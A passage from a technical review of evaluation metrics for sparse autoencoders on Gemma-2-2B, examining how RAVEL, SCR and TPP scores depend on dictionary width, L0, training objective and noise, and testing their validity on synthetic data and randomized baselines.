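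Gemma Scope covers sparser SAEs, for which L0 matters much more. The columns group SAEs with similar L0s, and the last column shows the densest SAE tested at each width.

| Width | L0 of 19–22 | L0 of 65–82 | Densest SAE (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.599 | 0.696 | 0.749 (445) |
| 32k | 0.642 | 0.708 | 0.745 (360) |
| 65k | 0.647 | 0.704 | 0.749 (297) |
| 131k | 0.641 | 0.708 | 0.749 (264) |
| 262k | 0.636 | 0.704 | 0.752 (243) |
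| 524k | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.756 (227) |
| 1 million | 0.591 | 0.693 | 0.742 (207) |

At 16k latents, raising L0 from 22 to 445 increases the RAVEL score by 0.15. Widening the dictionary from 16k to 524k latents at an L0 of about 70 does not increase it. For very sparse SAEs, with an L0 of about 20, the score peaks at 65k latents and then falls.

The wider SAEs reach similar scores with fewer active latents, so width has a small benefit even though the last column looks flat. The 16k SAEs scored 0.721 at an L0 of 176 and 0.749 at 445, so a 16k SAE with an L0 of 227 would probably score about 0.73. The 524k SAE with that L0 scored 0.756. A wide dictionary may therefore help only when enough latents can be active at once. Most of these figures come from a single SAE, so differences of about 0.01 mean little.

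These scores are much higher than those Ghosh and colleagues reported for similar SAEs. Their 65k JumpReLU SAE scored 0.582 at an L0 of 83, while Gemma Scope's scored 0.704 at an L0 of 72. Google trained on 16 times as many tokens, which could explain the gap, but so could different test settings or software. RAVEL scores are therefore safer to compare only within one set of measurements.

### The same two SAEs on RAVEL, SCR and TPP

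Chanin ran all three tests on two of the Gemma Scope SAEs in the table above, as part of a May 2026 audit of SAEBench. Moving from 16k to 65k latents raised RAVEL from 0.696 to 0.706. Cause rose from 0.655 to 0.676, and isolation was 0.736 for both. SCR and TPP mostly fell:

| Latents set to zero | SCR, 16k | SCR, 65k | TPP, 16k | TPP, 65k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
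| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.345 |

Differences in L0, as well as width, could contribute to these changes. Neuronpedia gives a measured L0 of 80 for the 16k SAE, whose nominal value is 82, and its listed configuration for the 65k SAE gives 72. An appendix to Chanin gives 124.7 for what appears to be the same 16k SAE, since its SCR and TPP scores closely match the public ones. L0 depends on which text and tokens are averaged, which may explain the higher figure.

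The wider SAE is therefore about 12% sparser by the nominal values, which affects the three scores differently:

- **RAVEL** rises with L0, so the lower L0 slightly hides the benefit of width. At 65k, going from an L0 of 72 to 141 adds 0.03, so matching the 16k SAE's L0 would add about 0.006. The adjusted gain of 0.016 is still small enough that a different training seed could account for much of it.
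- **SCR** fell slightly with L0 in Ghosh and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs. The difference in L0 is therefore unlikely to explain a drop from 0.287 to 0.174.
- **TPP** rises steeply with L0. At the rate seen in the same JumpReLU SAEs, the lower L0 would explain about a third of the drop at 20 latents.

Training length is another difference, since Google trained the 65k SAE on twice as many tokens and SCR can fall with longer training.

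Chanin's figures also allow a comparison that SAEBench's analysis of width lacks, with the number of zeroed latents growing in proportion to the dictionary. With 5 latents zeroed at 16k and 20 at 65k, SCR is 0.215 for the narrow SAE and 0.263 for the wide one, and TPP is 0.022 and 0.045. The wider dictionary is no worse in this comparison, so much of its apparent disadvantage comes from zeroing the same number of latents at every width.

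A larger budget doesn't fully make up for the extra width, since the best SCR at any budget is 0.410 at 16k latents and 0.364 at 65k. Scaling the budget also means that anyone checking the latents by hand has four times as many to read.

### How a trained mask avoids the penalty

RAVEL doesn't fix the number of latents in advance, and the settings Karvonen and colleagues list include no limit on how many the mask can select. If a 16k SAE represents a city's country with 10 latents and a 65k SAE splits it among 40, a fixed budget of 10 would miss 30 of them, but a mask could select all 40.

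A larger mask could still score lower if the extra latents also carried information about the language or continent, because swapping them would lower isolation. In Chanin's pair of SAEs, isolation didn't change. RAVEL scores fall at the largest widths when L0 is about 20, possibly because it is hard to train a mask on latents that rarely fire.

The mask may be only part of the reason, since swapping is also an easier test to pass than zeroing. Because SAEBench's RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, a wider dictionary can also score higher just by reconstructing the activation better.

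Running RAVEL with masks limited to 10, 20 or 50 latents would help separate these explanations. If the 65k SAE then fell behind the 16k one, the freedom to choose a large mask would explain much of the difference between RAVEL and the other two scores. If it stayed level, swapping and better reconstruction would be more likely reasons.

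## Whether the scores follow sparsity and reconstruction

Most new SAE designs aim to reconstruct activations better at a given L0, and their developers often compare them only on L0 and reconstruction. That comparison would be enough if disentanglement improved along with them. Within a single design, a disentanglement score that rises with L0 might be tracking either L0 or reconstruction, because an SAE that uses more latents per token also reconstructs better.

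### Scores as L0 rises

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEs with L0 values from 20 to about 1,000, well beyond the usual range of 20 to 200. No single L0 was best on every measure. RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at L0 values above 400, with a stronger pattern for TPP. SCR and sparse probing scores tended to be highest at moderate values. Loss recovered and absorption improved as L0 rose, but a language model could often describe latents better when L0 was low. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

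They show these trends as plots. The 65k SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues retrained with the same code give an idea of the size of the changes when L0 roughly doubles:

| | L0 | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 81 to 162 | +0.035 | −0.059 | +0.041 |
| JumpReLU | 83 to 167 | +0.048 | −0.024 | +0.031 |
| Matryoshka | 80 to 160 | +0.017 | −0.081 | +0.060 |
| ReLU | 107 to 220 | +0.007 | +0.036 | +0.003 |

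Each TPP change is weak evidence on its own. Judging by the noise Chanin measured on another 65k SAE at this layer, two single TPP scores with 20 latents zeroed must differ by about 0.06 for the difference to be reliable. But all four changes are positive, and SAEBench's much wider sweep has the same trend.

Karvonen and colleagues hadn't expected RAVEL and TPP scores to peak at such high L0. They attribute the result to very sparse SAEs having to combine concepts. If an activation contains 60 concepts and the SAE can use only 20 latents, it must either leave concepts out or put several into one latent. An experimenter can't change one concept alone when it shares a latent with others.

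This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the SCR results. Combined concepts should harm SCR too, since zeroing a latent for "female nurse" removes information about the profession as well as the gender. Perhaps the top 20 latents fire more often in a denser SAE. Zeroing them would then change the activations more, which tends to raise TPP but not SCR. RAVEL scores could rise for other reasons, since RAVEL's mask can select any number of latents and its interventions leave out the reconstruction error.

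### Comparing designs at different L0

Because the scores depend on L0, a comparison at unequal L0 can put two designs in the wrong order. In Ghosh and colleagues' RAVEL results, Matryoshka SAEs score higher than BatchTopK SAEs at similar L0, by 0.607 to 0.584 at about 80 and slightly at about 160. But a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 162 scores 0.619, so comparing it with the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 80 would make BatchTopK look better at separating attributes.

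Such mismatches can arise by accident, since designs trained with a sparsity penalty often miss their target L0. Averaging scores over a range of L0 values doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every design gains 0.04 on RAVEL each time L0 doubles, roughly what BatchTopK and JumpReLU gained above. If one design's SAEs have L0 values of 45, 60 and 90, and another's have 110, 150 and 190, the second design averages about 0.05 higher even if the two are equally good. That is twice Matryoshka's actual lead over BatchTopK at an L0 of 80. This is why Karvonen and colleagues warn against ranking designs by the averages they report over L0 values of 40 to 200.

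They recommend training several SAEs of each design, with L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside comparable baselines. A better design should score higher across that whole range. The same concern applies to BeFOND's RAVEL lead, since Vafaii and colleagues don't list its L0.

### Is there a correct L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 is more than a trade-off, because each dictionary has a correct L0 for the data it learns from. They claim that an SAE whose L0 is too high or too low mixes concepts that should be separate.

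An example adapted from their proof shows what happens when L0 is too low. Suppose the model has two concepts, A and B, with perpendicular directions. Of 100 tokens, 40 contain only A, 40 contain both, and 20 contain neither. The SAE has one latent for each concept but can use only one latent per token.

| | Latent points along A | Latent mixes A and B (0.6 to 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on a token with only A | 0 | 0.31 |
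| Squared error on a token with both | 1 | 0.08 |
| Total over 100 tokens | 40 | about 15 |

The correct latent reconstructs worse, so training moves away from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this holds for any number of concepts, provided some tokens contain more of them than the SAE can use latents. If a correct latent for concept $i$ tilts by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards concept $j$, the average error changes at the rate

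$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

where $P$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires and concept $j$ is present but its latent doesn't fire. The strengths of the two concepts on those tokens are $m_i$ and $m_j$. In the example, $P$ is 0.4 and both strengths are 1, so a tilt of 0.1 lowers the average error by about 0.08, from an initial 0.40. Unlike absorption, this doesn't require one concept to imply the other. They only have to occur together sometimes.

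Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 on artificial data with five concepts, of which two were present on average. When one concept tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four took on some of its direction, which agrees with the proof. When it tended not to occur with them, the latents took on some of the opposite direction. The proof doesn't cover this second result because it assumes an SAE without biases and concepts with positive strengths.

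A larger test had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 exactly. At an L0 of 5 every latent was mixed, while at 18 many were still correct. Too low an L0 also did more lasting damage. When the researchers started training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the right concepts, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

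At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE with mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true directions had an error of 4.88. Judging the two by sparsity and reconstruction would therefore favor the trained SAE over the correct dictionary.

### Estimating the correct L0 in Gemma

Nobody knows how many concepts are present in a real activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the decoder. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) over all pairs of latent directions. If many latents contain a little of the same common concept, their directions overlap more. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a third direction have a similarity of 0.09. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

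At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. As L0 fell further, overlap eventually rose sharply, and sparse probing did best just before that rise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 at this layer at about 200 to 250 and found that most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. They are more confident that an L0 can be too low than about the exact optimum, because some of the curves, such as the one for layer 5, are nearly flat over a wide range around the lowest point.

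If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate is right, SAEBench's compromise L0 of 50 to 150 is too low for this layer. Less mixing could explain why RAVEL and TPP improve as L0 approaches 200, but not why both scores are even higher at L0 above 400, where mixing should increase again. It also doesn't explain why SCR falls as L0 rises from 80 to 160 in three of the four retrained designs, since cleaner latents should make it easier to remove gender information without damaging profession information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested sparse probing but none of the three disentanglement scores, so the evidence linking correct L0 to disentanglement is indirect.

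The best L0 may also depend on the SAE's architecture and width. At L0s above the estimated optimum, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. With BatchTopK's single threshold, some latents may fire too often while others fire too rarely. In their artificial data, a dictionary with room for only half of the 50 concepts did best at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11. A wider dictionary should therefore need a higher L0. This fits the Gemma Scope results on RAVEL, where the widest SAEs did relatively badly at an L0 of about 20.

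Even when the true concepts are known, the best L0 depends on the metric. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, with L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, the latents' directions matched the true ones equally well or slightly better. But in four designs the latents fired steadily less accurately, and in Matryoshka SAEs firing accuracy peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. A successful intervention needs both accurate directions and accurate firing, because a latent with the right direction is of little use if it fires on the wrong tokens.

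### Loss recovered and the ranking of designs

Across architectures, reconstruction predicts disentanglement poorly. The table compares Karvonen and colleagues' ranking of architectures by loss recovered (65k-width SAEs, L0 below 100) with their general order on RAVEL, SCR and TPP (L0 from 40 to 200).

| | Loss recovered | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1st | middle |
| TopK | 2nd | middle |
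| JumpReLU | 3rd | middle |
| Gated | 4th | middle |
| Matryoshka | 5th | best |
| P-anneal | 6th | middle |
| ReLU | 7th | worst |

ReLU has the worst disentanglement scores and the worst reconstruction, but Matryoshka has the best disentanglement scores and only the fifth-best reconstruction. From an L0 of 100 to 500, most designs recover about the same share of the loss, and only P-anneal and ReLU still recover clearly less. In that range, reconstruction is even less useful for predicting the other designs' disentanglement scores.

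Spearman's rank correlation gives a rough measure of how well the two orders agree, from −1 if they are opposite to 1 if they are identical. If the five middle designs are treated as tied, the correlation is 0.27 for all seven designs and 0.65 without Matryoshka. Depending on the true order of the middle five, the first figure could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.64, and the second from −0.14 to 1.

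Even the correlation of 0.65 depends entirely on ReLU. Without ReLU and Matryoshka, the remaining five designs are tied, so there is no correlation to calculate. Karvonen and colleagues likewise say in their March 2025 update that the designs built mainly for better reconstruction are often hard to tell apart on SAEBench's other measures. A fuller calculation could use the individual scores in their online results browser and compare each pair of designs at the same L0.

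### Training for the model's predictions

These designs differ in many ways besides reconstruction. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, changed the training objective while keeping the architecture the same. An ordinary SAE learns to copy the activation, but errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage to the model's predictions. End-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues had introduced, therefore also penalises changes in the predictions. Karvonen's version of the loss is

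$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The code recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch so that both terms count equally. If the squared error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, $\alpha$ is 200 and the total stays at 2. This keeps the loss on its original scale, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training still has about the right strength. (The code also adds a tiny constant to the KL divergence in the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero.)

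Karvonen trained TopK SAEs with 65k latents on Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values of 20, 40, 80 and 160. Some were trained end to end, using the combined loss for all 500 million tokens. Others used squared error alone for the first 475 million tokens and were fine-tuned with the combined loss for the last 25 million. The fine-tuned SAEs did as well as the end-to-end ones or better at every L0 except 20, in about half the training time. Fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the rise in cross-entropy caused by the SAE.

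The end-to-end SAEs had similar cross-entropy to the fine-tuned ones but notably lower RAVEL, SCR and TPP scores, and they did worse on absorption. Two SAEs can therefore give similar predictions without having similar latents. The earlier GPT-2 experiments showed a similar pattern at layer 5, where Apollo's end-to-end SAEs preserved more facts about countries than Bloom's but separated them less well.

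Karvonen suggests that correlated training data may be the cause. End-to-end training has to process whole passages in order, whereas ordinary training can shuffle activations from many texts. But in this experiment all the SAEs saw the same data in the same unshuffled order, so correlated data can't be the whole explanation unless it does more harm under the combined loss. In a separate fine-tuning test, raising the batch size from 2 passages to 32 made no significant difference to SAEBench scores. That also counts against the explanation, though nobody has repeated the test with full end-to-end training.

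### Fine-tuning ReLU and TopK SAEs

Karvonen then fine-tuned existing ReLU and TopK SAEs from SAEBench for 15 million tokens, about 3% of their original training. Cross-entropy improved in both designs, but the disentanglement scores moved in different directions:

| | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | rises substantially | falls | falls |
| TopK | falls | rises | rises |

The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. In the earlier experiment, where Karvonen trained the TopK SAEs from scratch, fine-tuning slightly lowered SCR and TPP instead. The TopK gains were clearer with the best number of zeroed latents for each SAE than with 20. Karvonen plots these scores without listing them, so it is hard to judge how many of the smaller changes exceed the noise.

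Karvonen offers two reasons why ReLU SAEs might respond differently to fine-tuning. They start with worse reconstruction, so they have more room to improve, and the L1 penalty makes their latents fire too weakly, which fine-tuning may partly correct. The way the scores are computed may also matter, because RAVEL is the only one of the three that better reconstruction can directly raise. That fits the ReLU results, but not the fall in RAVEL for TopK SAEs, whose reconstruction also improved.

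A change in L0 could produce similar effects, since RAVEL scores rise with L0. Karvonen found that fine-tuning could shift the L0 of ReLU SAEs. To keep L0 steady, the code lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.1% at each step if too few latents are active and raises it by 0.1% otherwise. A large shift in L0 is therefore unlikely to explain the ReLU gains on RAVEL.

Another of Karvonen's tests suggests why cross-entropy and disentanglement don't always improve together. Karvonen left the SAE unchanged and trained a small linear correction to its output. The correction can't affect which latents fire or how strongly, yet it achieved about 60% of the cross-entropy improvement from fine-tuning. Much of the damage to the model's predictions therefore comes from errors that a simple adjustment can fix without changing how the SAE sorts concepts into latents.

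### Where reconstruction is a useful guide

Training an SAE for longer is a cleaner test of whether scores follow reconstruction, because reconstruction improves while architecture, width and L0 stay the same. In Chanin's long training runs of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, squared error fell and RAVEL scores rose throughout in all four, but SCR declined in the BatchTopK SAEs. TPP improved with up to 10 latents zeroed but declined with 50 or more, in all four SAEs.

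Combined with the earlier results on width, this gives three ways to improve reconstruction within a design:

| | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise L0 | rises | best at moderate L0 | rises |
| Widen the dictionary | steady or rises slightly, except at very low L0 | falls in most designs | falls in Gemma Scope |
| Train for longer | rises | falls in BatchTopK | depends on how many latents are zeroed |

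Among SAEs of the same design, RAVEL scores track reconstruction fairly well, perhaps partly because poor reconstruction itself lowers the score. Running the same SAEs with the reconstruction error added back would test this. If RAVEL scores then stopped improving with longer training, better reconstruction would explain the gains, and the latents would not have become better at separating attributes. SCR scores have no consistent relation to reconstruction, even within a design, and TPP scores track L0 more closely than reconstruction.

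ReLU has the worst reconstruction and the worst disentanglement of the designs, but reconstruction doesn't predict which of the others will separate concepts best. Nor does it reliably predict disentanglement across training objectives, since end-to-end training reduced disentanglement without worsening cross-entropy. Reconstruction is a rough guide to RAVEL scores when choosing between two settings of one design, but choosing between designs requires measuring disentanglement directly, at matched L0.

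## How reliable the scores are

Most of the comparisons so far assume that SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores are accurate, and they often use a single SAE per setting. In the May 2026 audit of SAEBench, Chanin checked whether each score stays the same when recomputed, improves as an SAE trains, differs measurably between SAEs, and matches the ground truth on artificial data. SCR and TPP failed several of these checks, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. RAVEL's average score did better, but Chanin couldn't apply the most important check to it.

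### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin scored the same 65k Gemma Scope SAE from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with five random seeds, recomputing the activations each time. Because the SAE never changed, any spread in the scores is noise from the test.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
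| RAVEL, isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP is the noisiest for its size. Its standard deviation is 23% of the mean with 50 latents zeroed and 39% with 10.

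RAVEL's average varies much less between runs than the cause and isolation scores it combines. Its standard deviation is 0.001, compared with about 0.013 if the errors in the two scores were independent. The errors almost cancel because a run with a higher cause score has a lower isolation score by nearly the same amount. This is probably because mask training stops at slightly different points on the same trade-off, so the number of latents swapped varies slightly. One run is therefore enough to measure an SAE's average, but not to show whether the SAE is better at cause or at isolation.

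### The smallest difference a single run can support

The last column of the table shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for the difference to be meaningful, if each SAE is scored only once.

Suppose the two SAEs are equally good and each score has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances add, so the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ were known exactly, 95% of such differences would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or 2.77 standard deviations. But Chanin had only an estimate $s$ from five runs, which could itself be too low. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the value from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

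$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.776 \times 1.414\, s \approx 3.93\,s$$

In Ghosh and colleagues' retrained 65k SAEs, Matryoshka scored 0.091 on TPP and BatchTopK scored 0.019, at an L0 of about 80 and with 20 latents zeroed. The difference of 0.072 is just above the reliability threshold of $3.93\times0.016 = 0.063$. On a 16k SAE, Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.021 for the same test. Using that figure instead of 0.016 raises the threshold to 0.083, so the lead would not count as reliable.

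Scoring each SAE several times lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs per SAE, Chanin's formula is $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$, which is about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. The audit's appendix gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from the formula. Using them would mean counting too many chance differences as real.

These thresholds cover only noise in the scoring. Retraining the same design from another seed gives a different SAE, whose score can differ by more than that noise. Across five training seeds, Vafaii and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.018 for RAVEL's cause score, 0.021 for isolation and, as already mentioned, 0.009 for the average. Putting 0.009 into the same formula raises the threshold for the average from 0.004 to 0.035. Matryoshka's RAVEL lead of 0.023 over BatchTopK is therefore too large to be scoring noise, but on its own it could be due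 to the choice of training seed.

### Do the scores improve with training?

Chanin scored the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs from the long training runs at 28 checkpoints each. SCR with 10 latents zeroed fell during training in both BatchTopK SAEs. With 500 latents zeroed, SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs, and TPP dropped by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens.

Chanin treats a score that falls during training as faulty, since it would favour a barely trained SAE over a finished one. This assumes that training makes an SAE better at whatever the score measures, which may be wrong for SCR. If longer training spreads information about gender over more latents in ordinary SAEs, as the earlier results suggest, a good test of whether 10 latents contain all of it should give lower scores as training continues. This would also explain why SCR with 10 latents didn't fall in either Matryoshka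 SAE.

This defence is much weaker at 500 latents. That many should include most of the latents a concept is split across, and the Matryoshka SAEs' scores also fell. It is more likely that the extra latents also carry information that the test is supposed to leave unchanged.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

For the same four SAEs, Chanin calculated the ratio of the spread between the SAEs to the jitter between checkpoints of a single SAE, after removing the overall trend. A ratio of 1 means that the differences between SAEs are no larger than the jitter. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error and 3.5 to 3.9 for SCR with 20 latents or fewer. For RAVEL, it was 2.6 for the average score, 1.0 for the cause score and 0.7 for the isolation score. For TPP, it was 3.0 to 3.9 with 50 and 100 latents, but only 1.1 to 1.6 with 5, 10 or 500. By this measure, SCR with 20 latents or fewer separates different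 designs better than RAVEL does.

Researchers more often need to compare SAEs that are nearly the same. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested sizes the training code drew at each step, from one to four. Each variant had three training seeds and nine usable checkpoints per run, which gives 108 scores for each metric. Chanin then split the variance of the scores into three parts and calculated the share due to the variant:

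$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations of pure random noise, this share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. In the real data, only 7 of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20. Four of them measure reconstruction or count live latents, two come from a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and the last is RAVEL's average, at 0.25. SCR and TPP with 10 latents had shares of 0.09 and 0.10.

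RAVEL's result is less secure than the simulation suggests, because the simulation treated all 108 scores as independent. The nine checkpoints from one run share a training seed, and their scores tend to be high or low together. Each variant's average covers three seeds, so seed differences alone would give the averages about a third of the seed variance. RAVEL's seed share was 0.26, so the variant share would be about 0.09 even if all four variants were equally good. The observed share was 0.25, or 2.9 times that, but a standard F-test, which compares variances, needs a ratio of about 4.1 for significance at the 5% level with four variants and three seeds. The order of the variants also differed between seeds, with an average rank correlation of only 0.20.

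The share can also understate a score's reliability. TPP with 500 latents had a share of 0.05, mostly because its long decline during training counts as checkpoint variance. Yet the same variant scored best in all three seeds, and the seeds' rankings of the variants correlated at 0.87.

For SCR and TPP with 10 latents, a different variant scored best on each of the three seeds. Chanin points out that random rankings would produce this result 38% of the time, so it isn't further evidence against the two metrics. The variants may also have been equally good at isolating concepts, in which case no accurate score could separate them. Either way, a single run at these settings is a poor way to choose between similar SAEs. The metrics' rankings were also much less correlated with each other for the four Matryoshka variants (0.08 on average) than for the four very different SAEs (0.44).

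### Artificial data with known features

A score can be repeatable without measuring disentanglement. Checking its accuracy requires knowing which features the activations contain, and nobody knows this for a real language model.

*SynthSAEBench* replaces the model with a program that makes artificial activations. It has 16,384 features, and each is a fixed direction in a space with 768 dimensions. For every sample the program decides which features are active and how strongly, then adds them up:

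$$a = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero when the feature is inactive), and $b$ is a constant offset. About 34 features are active in a typical sample. The features' base frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% of samples.

Two thirds of the features form 128 trees. Each tree has a root with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, or 85 features in all. A child can be active only when its parent is, and two siblings are never active together. In the same way, every pig is a mammal, but no pig is a dog. As with real text, this structure encourages an SAE to absorb general features into specific ones. The remaining features are not in any tree, and weak random correlations link features throughout the data.

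Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data. Each had 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because real SAEs probably can't cover everything in a language model either. One measure of their true quality pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize the total match, then averages the cosine similarity between the paired directions. The other, an F1 score, measures whether each latent fires when its feature is active and stays off otherwise.

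Chanin then built artificial versions of the tests. For SCR, two features from different trees represent profession and gender. Chanin trains a probe only on samples where both features are active or neither is, and zeroes the latents most associated with the unwanted feature. For TPP, four sibling features from the bottom of a tree represent the professions. RAVEL has no artificial version because it needs a language model that answers questions.

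If a score is valid, better SAEs should get higher scores. The table gives the rank correlations across the 35 SAEs.

| Latents set to zero | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR and true directions | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| SCR and true firing | +0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
| TPP and true directions | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP and true firing | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |

SCR is a reasonable guide with 10 latents, but it is misleading with 500 because the better SAEs tend to score lower. TPP scores with 10 latents are unrelated to the quality of the directions, and SAEs whose latents fire more accurately tend to score worse. Chanin also ran TPP on features outside the 4,096 most frequent, for which the SAEs should have no latents of their own. The correlation with true directions was higher for these features, at 0.42 with 10 latents, so TPP may be responding to latents that mix several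 features.

### Why a perfect dictionary can lose

Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, whose latents are exactly the first 4,096 features and fire with the right strength. On SCR with 10 latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is a more serious problem for the metric than a moderate correlation, since no SAE of that width could represent those features more faithfully.

The narrow width may be part of the reason. Suppose the unwanted feature is "mammal", which has a latent, while "pig" is too rare to have one. Zeroing the perfect "mammal" latent leaves "pig" in the activation, and a probe can still use "pig" to detect that a mammal is present. A trained SAE whose "mammal" latent includes some of the "pig" direction would remove more of that evidence, so its less accurate latent would get a higher SCR score. The same could happen with a language model, where even a wide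 SAE leaves out many rare features.

The figures for 500 latents may exaggerate the problem. In these SAEs, 500 latents are 12% of the dictionary, while in a 65k SAE they are less than 1%. Zeroing 12% of even a good dictionary to remove one feature is bound to destroy other information. But the correlation was already negative (−0.31) with 50 latents, which are 1.2% of the dictionary.

Chanin repeated the tests on three altered versions of the data. SCR's correlation with true directions at 10 latents was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, 0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired one and a half times as often. Chanin considers these differences too large to be chance, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. With five items, the rank correlation between two unrelated lists has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the differences are weak evidence that SCR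 stops working on some kinds of data. TPP did better on all three altered versions than on the original, but this is also weak evidence that it works better on some kinds of data.

### Shuffling the decoder

Another way to test a score is to break an SAE on purpose. Chanin took a 16k Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so each latent fired on the right text but added another latent's direction. A more heavily damaged version had random weights throughout and a threshold that kept L0 the same. The scores are averages of three runs.

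| | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, average | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |

(The intact SAE's SCR score is lower than in other tests because Chanin used fewer datasets here.)

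Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire, so shuffling the decoder doesn't change them. SCR drops to zero, as it should. TPP appears to do the same, but the intact SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over the three runs, so a drop of 0.042 isn't conclusive.

The drop in the RAVEL score is large and far exceeds the score's noise, but it is weak evidence about disentanglement. SAEBench's version of RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, so a reconstruction this bad lowers the score by itself. An SAE that reconstructs well but has poor directions would be a harder test of RAVEL.

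### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to that case. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the latent directions stay random and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that detect each latent's input stay random, while the thresholds and directions can change. In the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder can learn, but every direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows means and standard deviations over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

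| | Variance explained | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |

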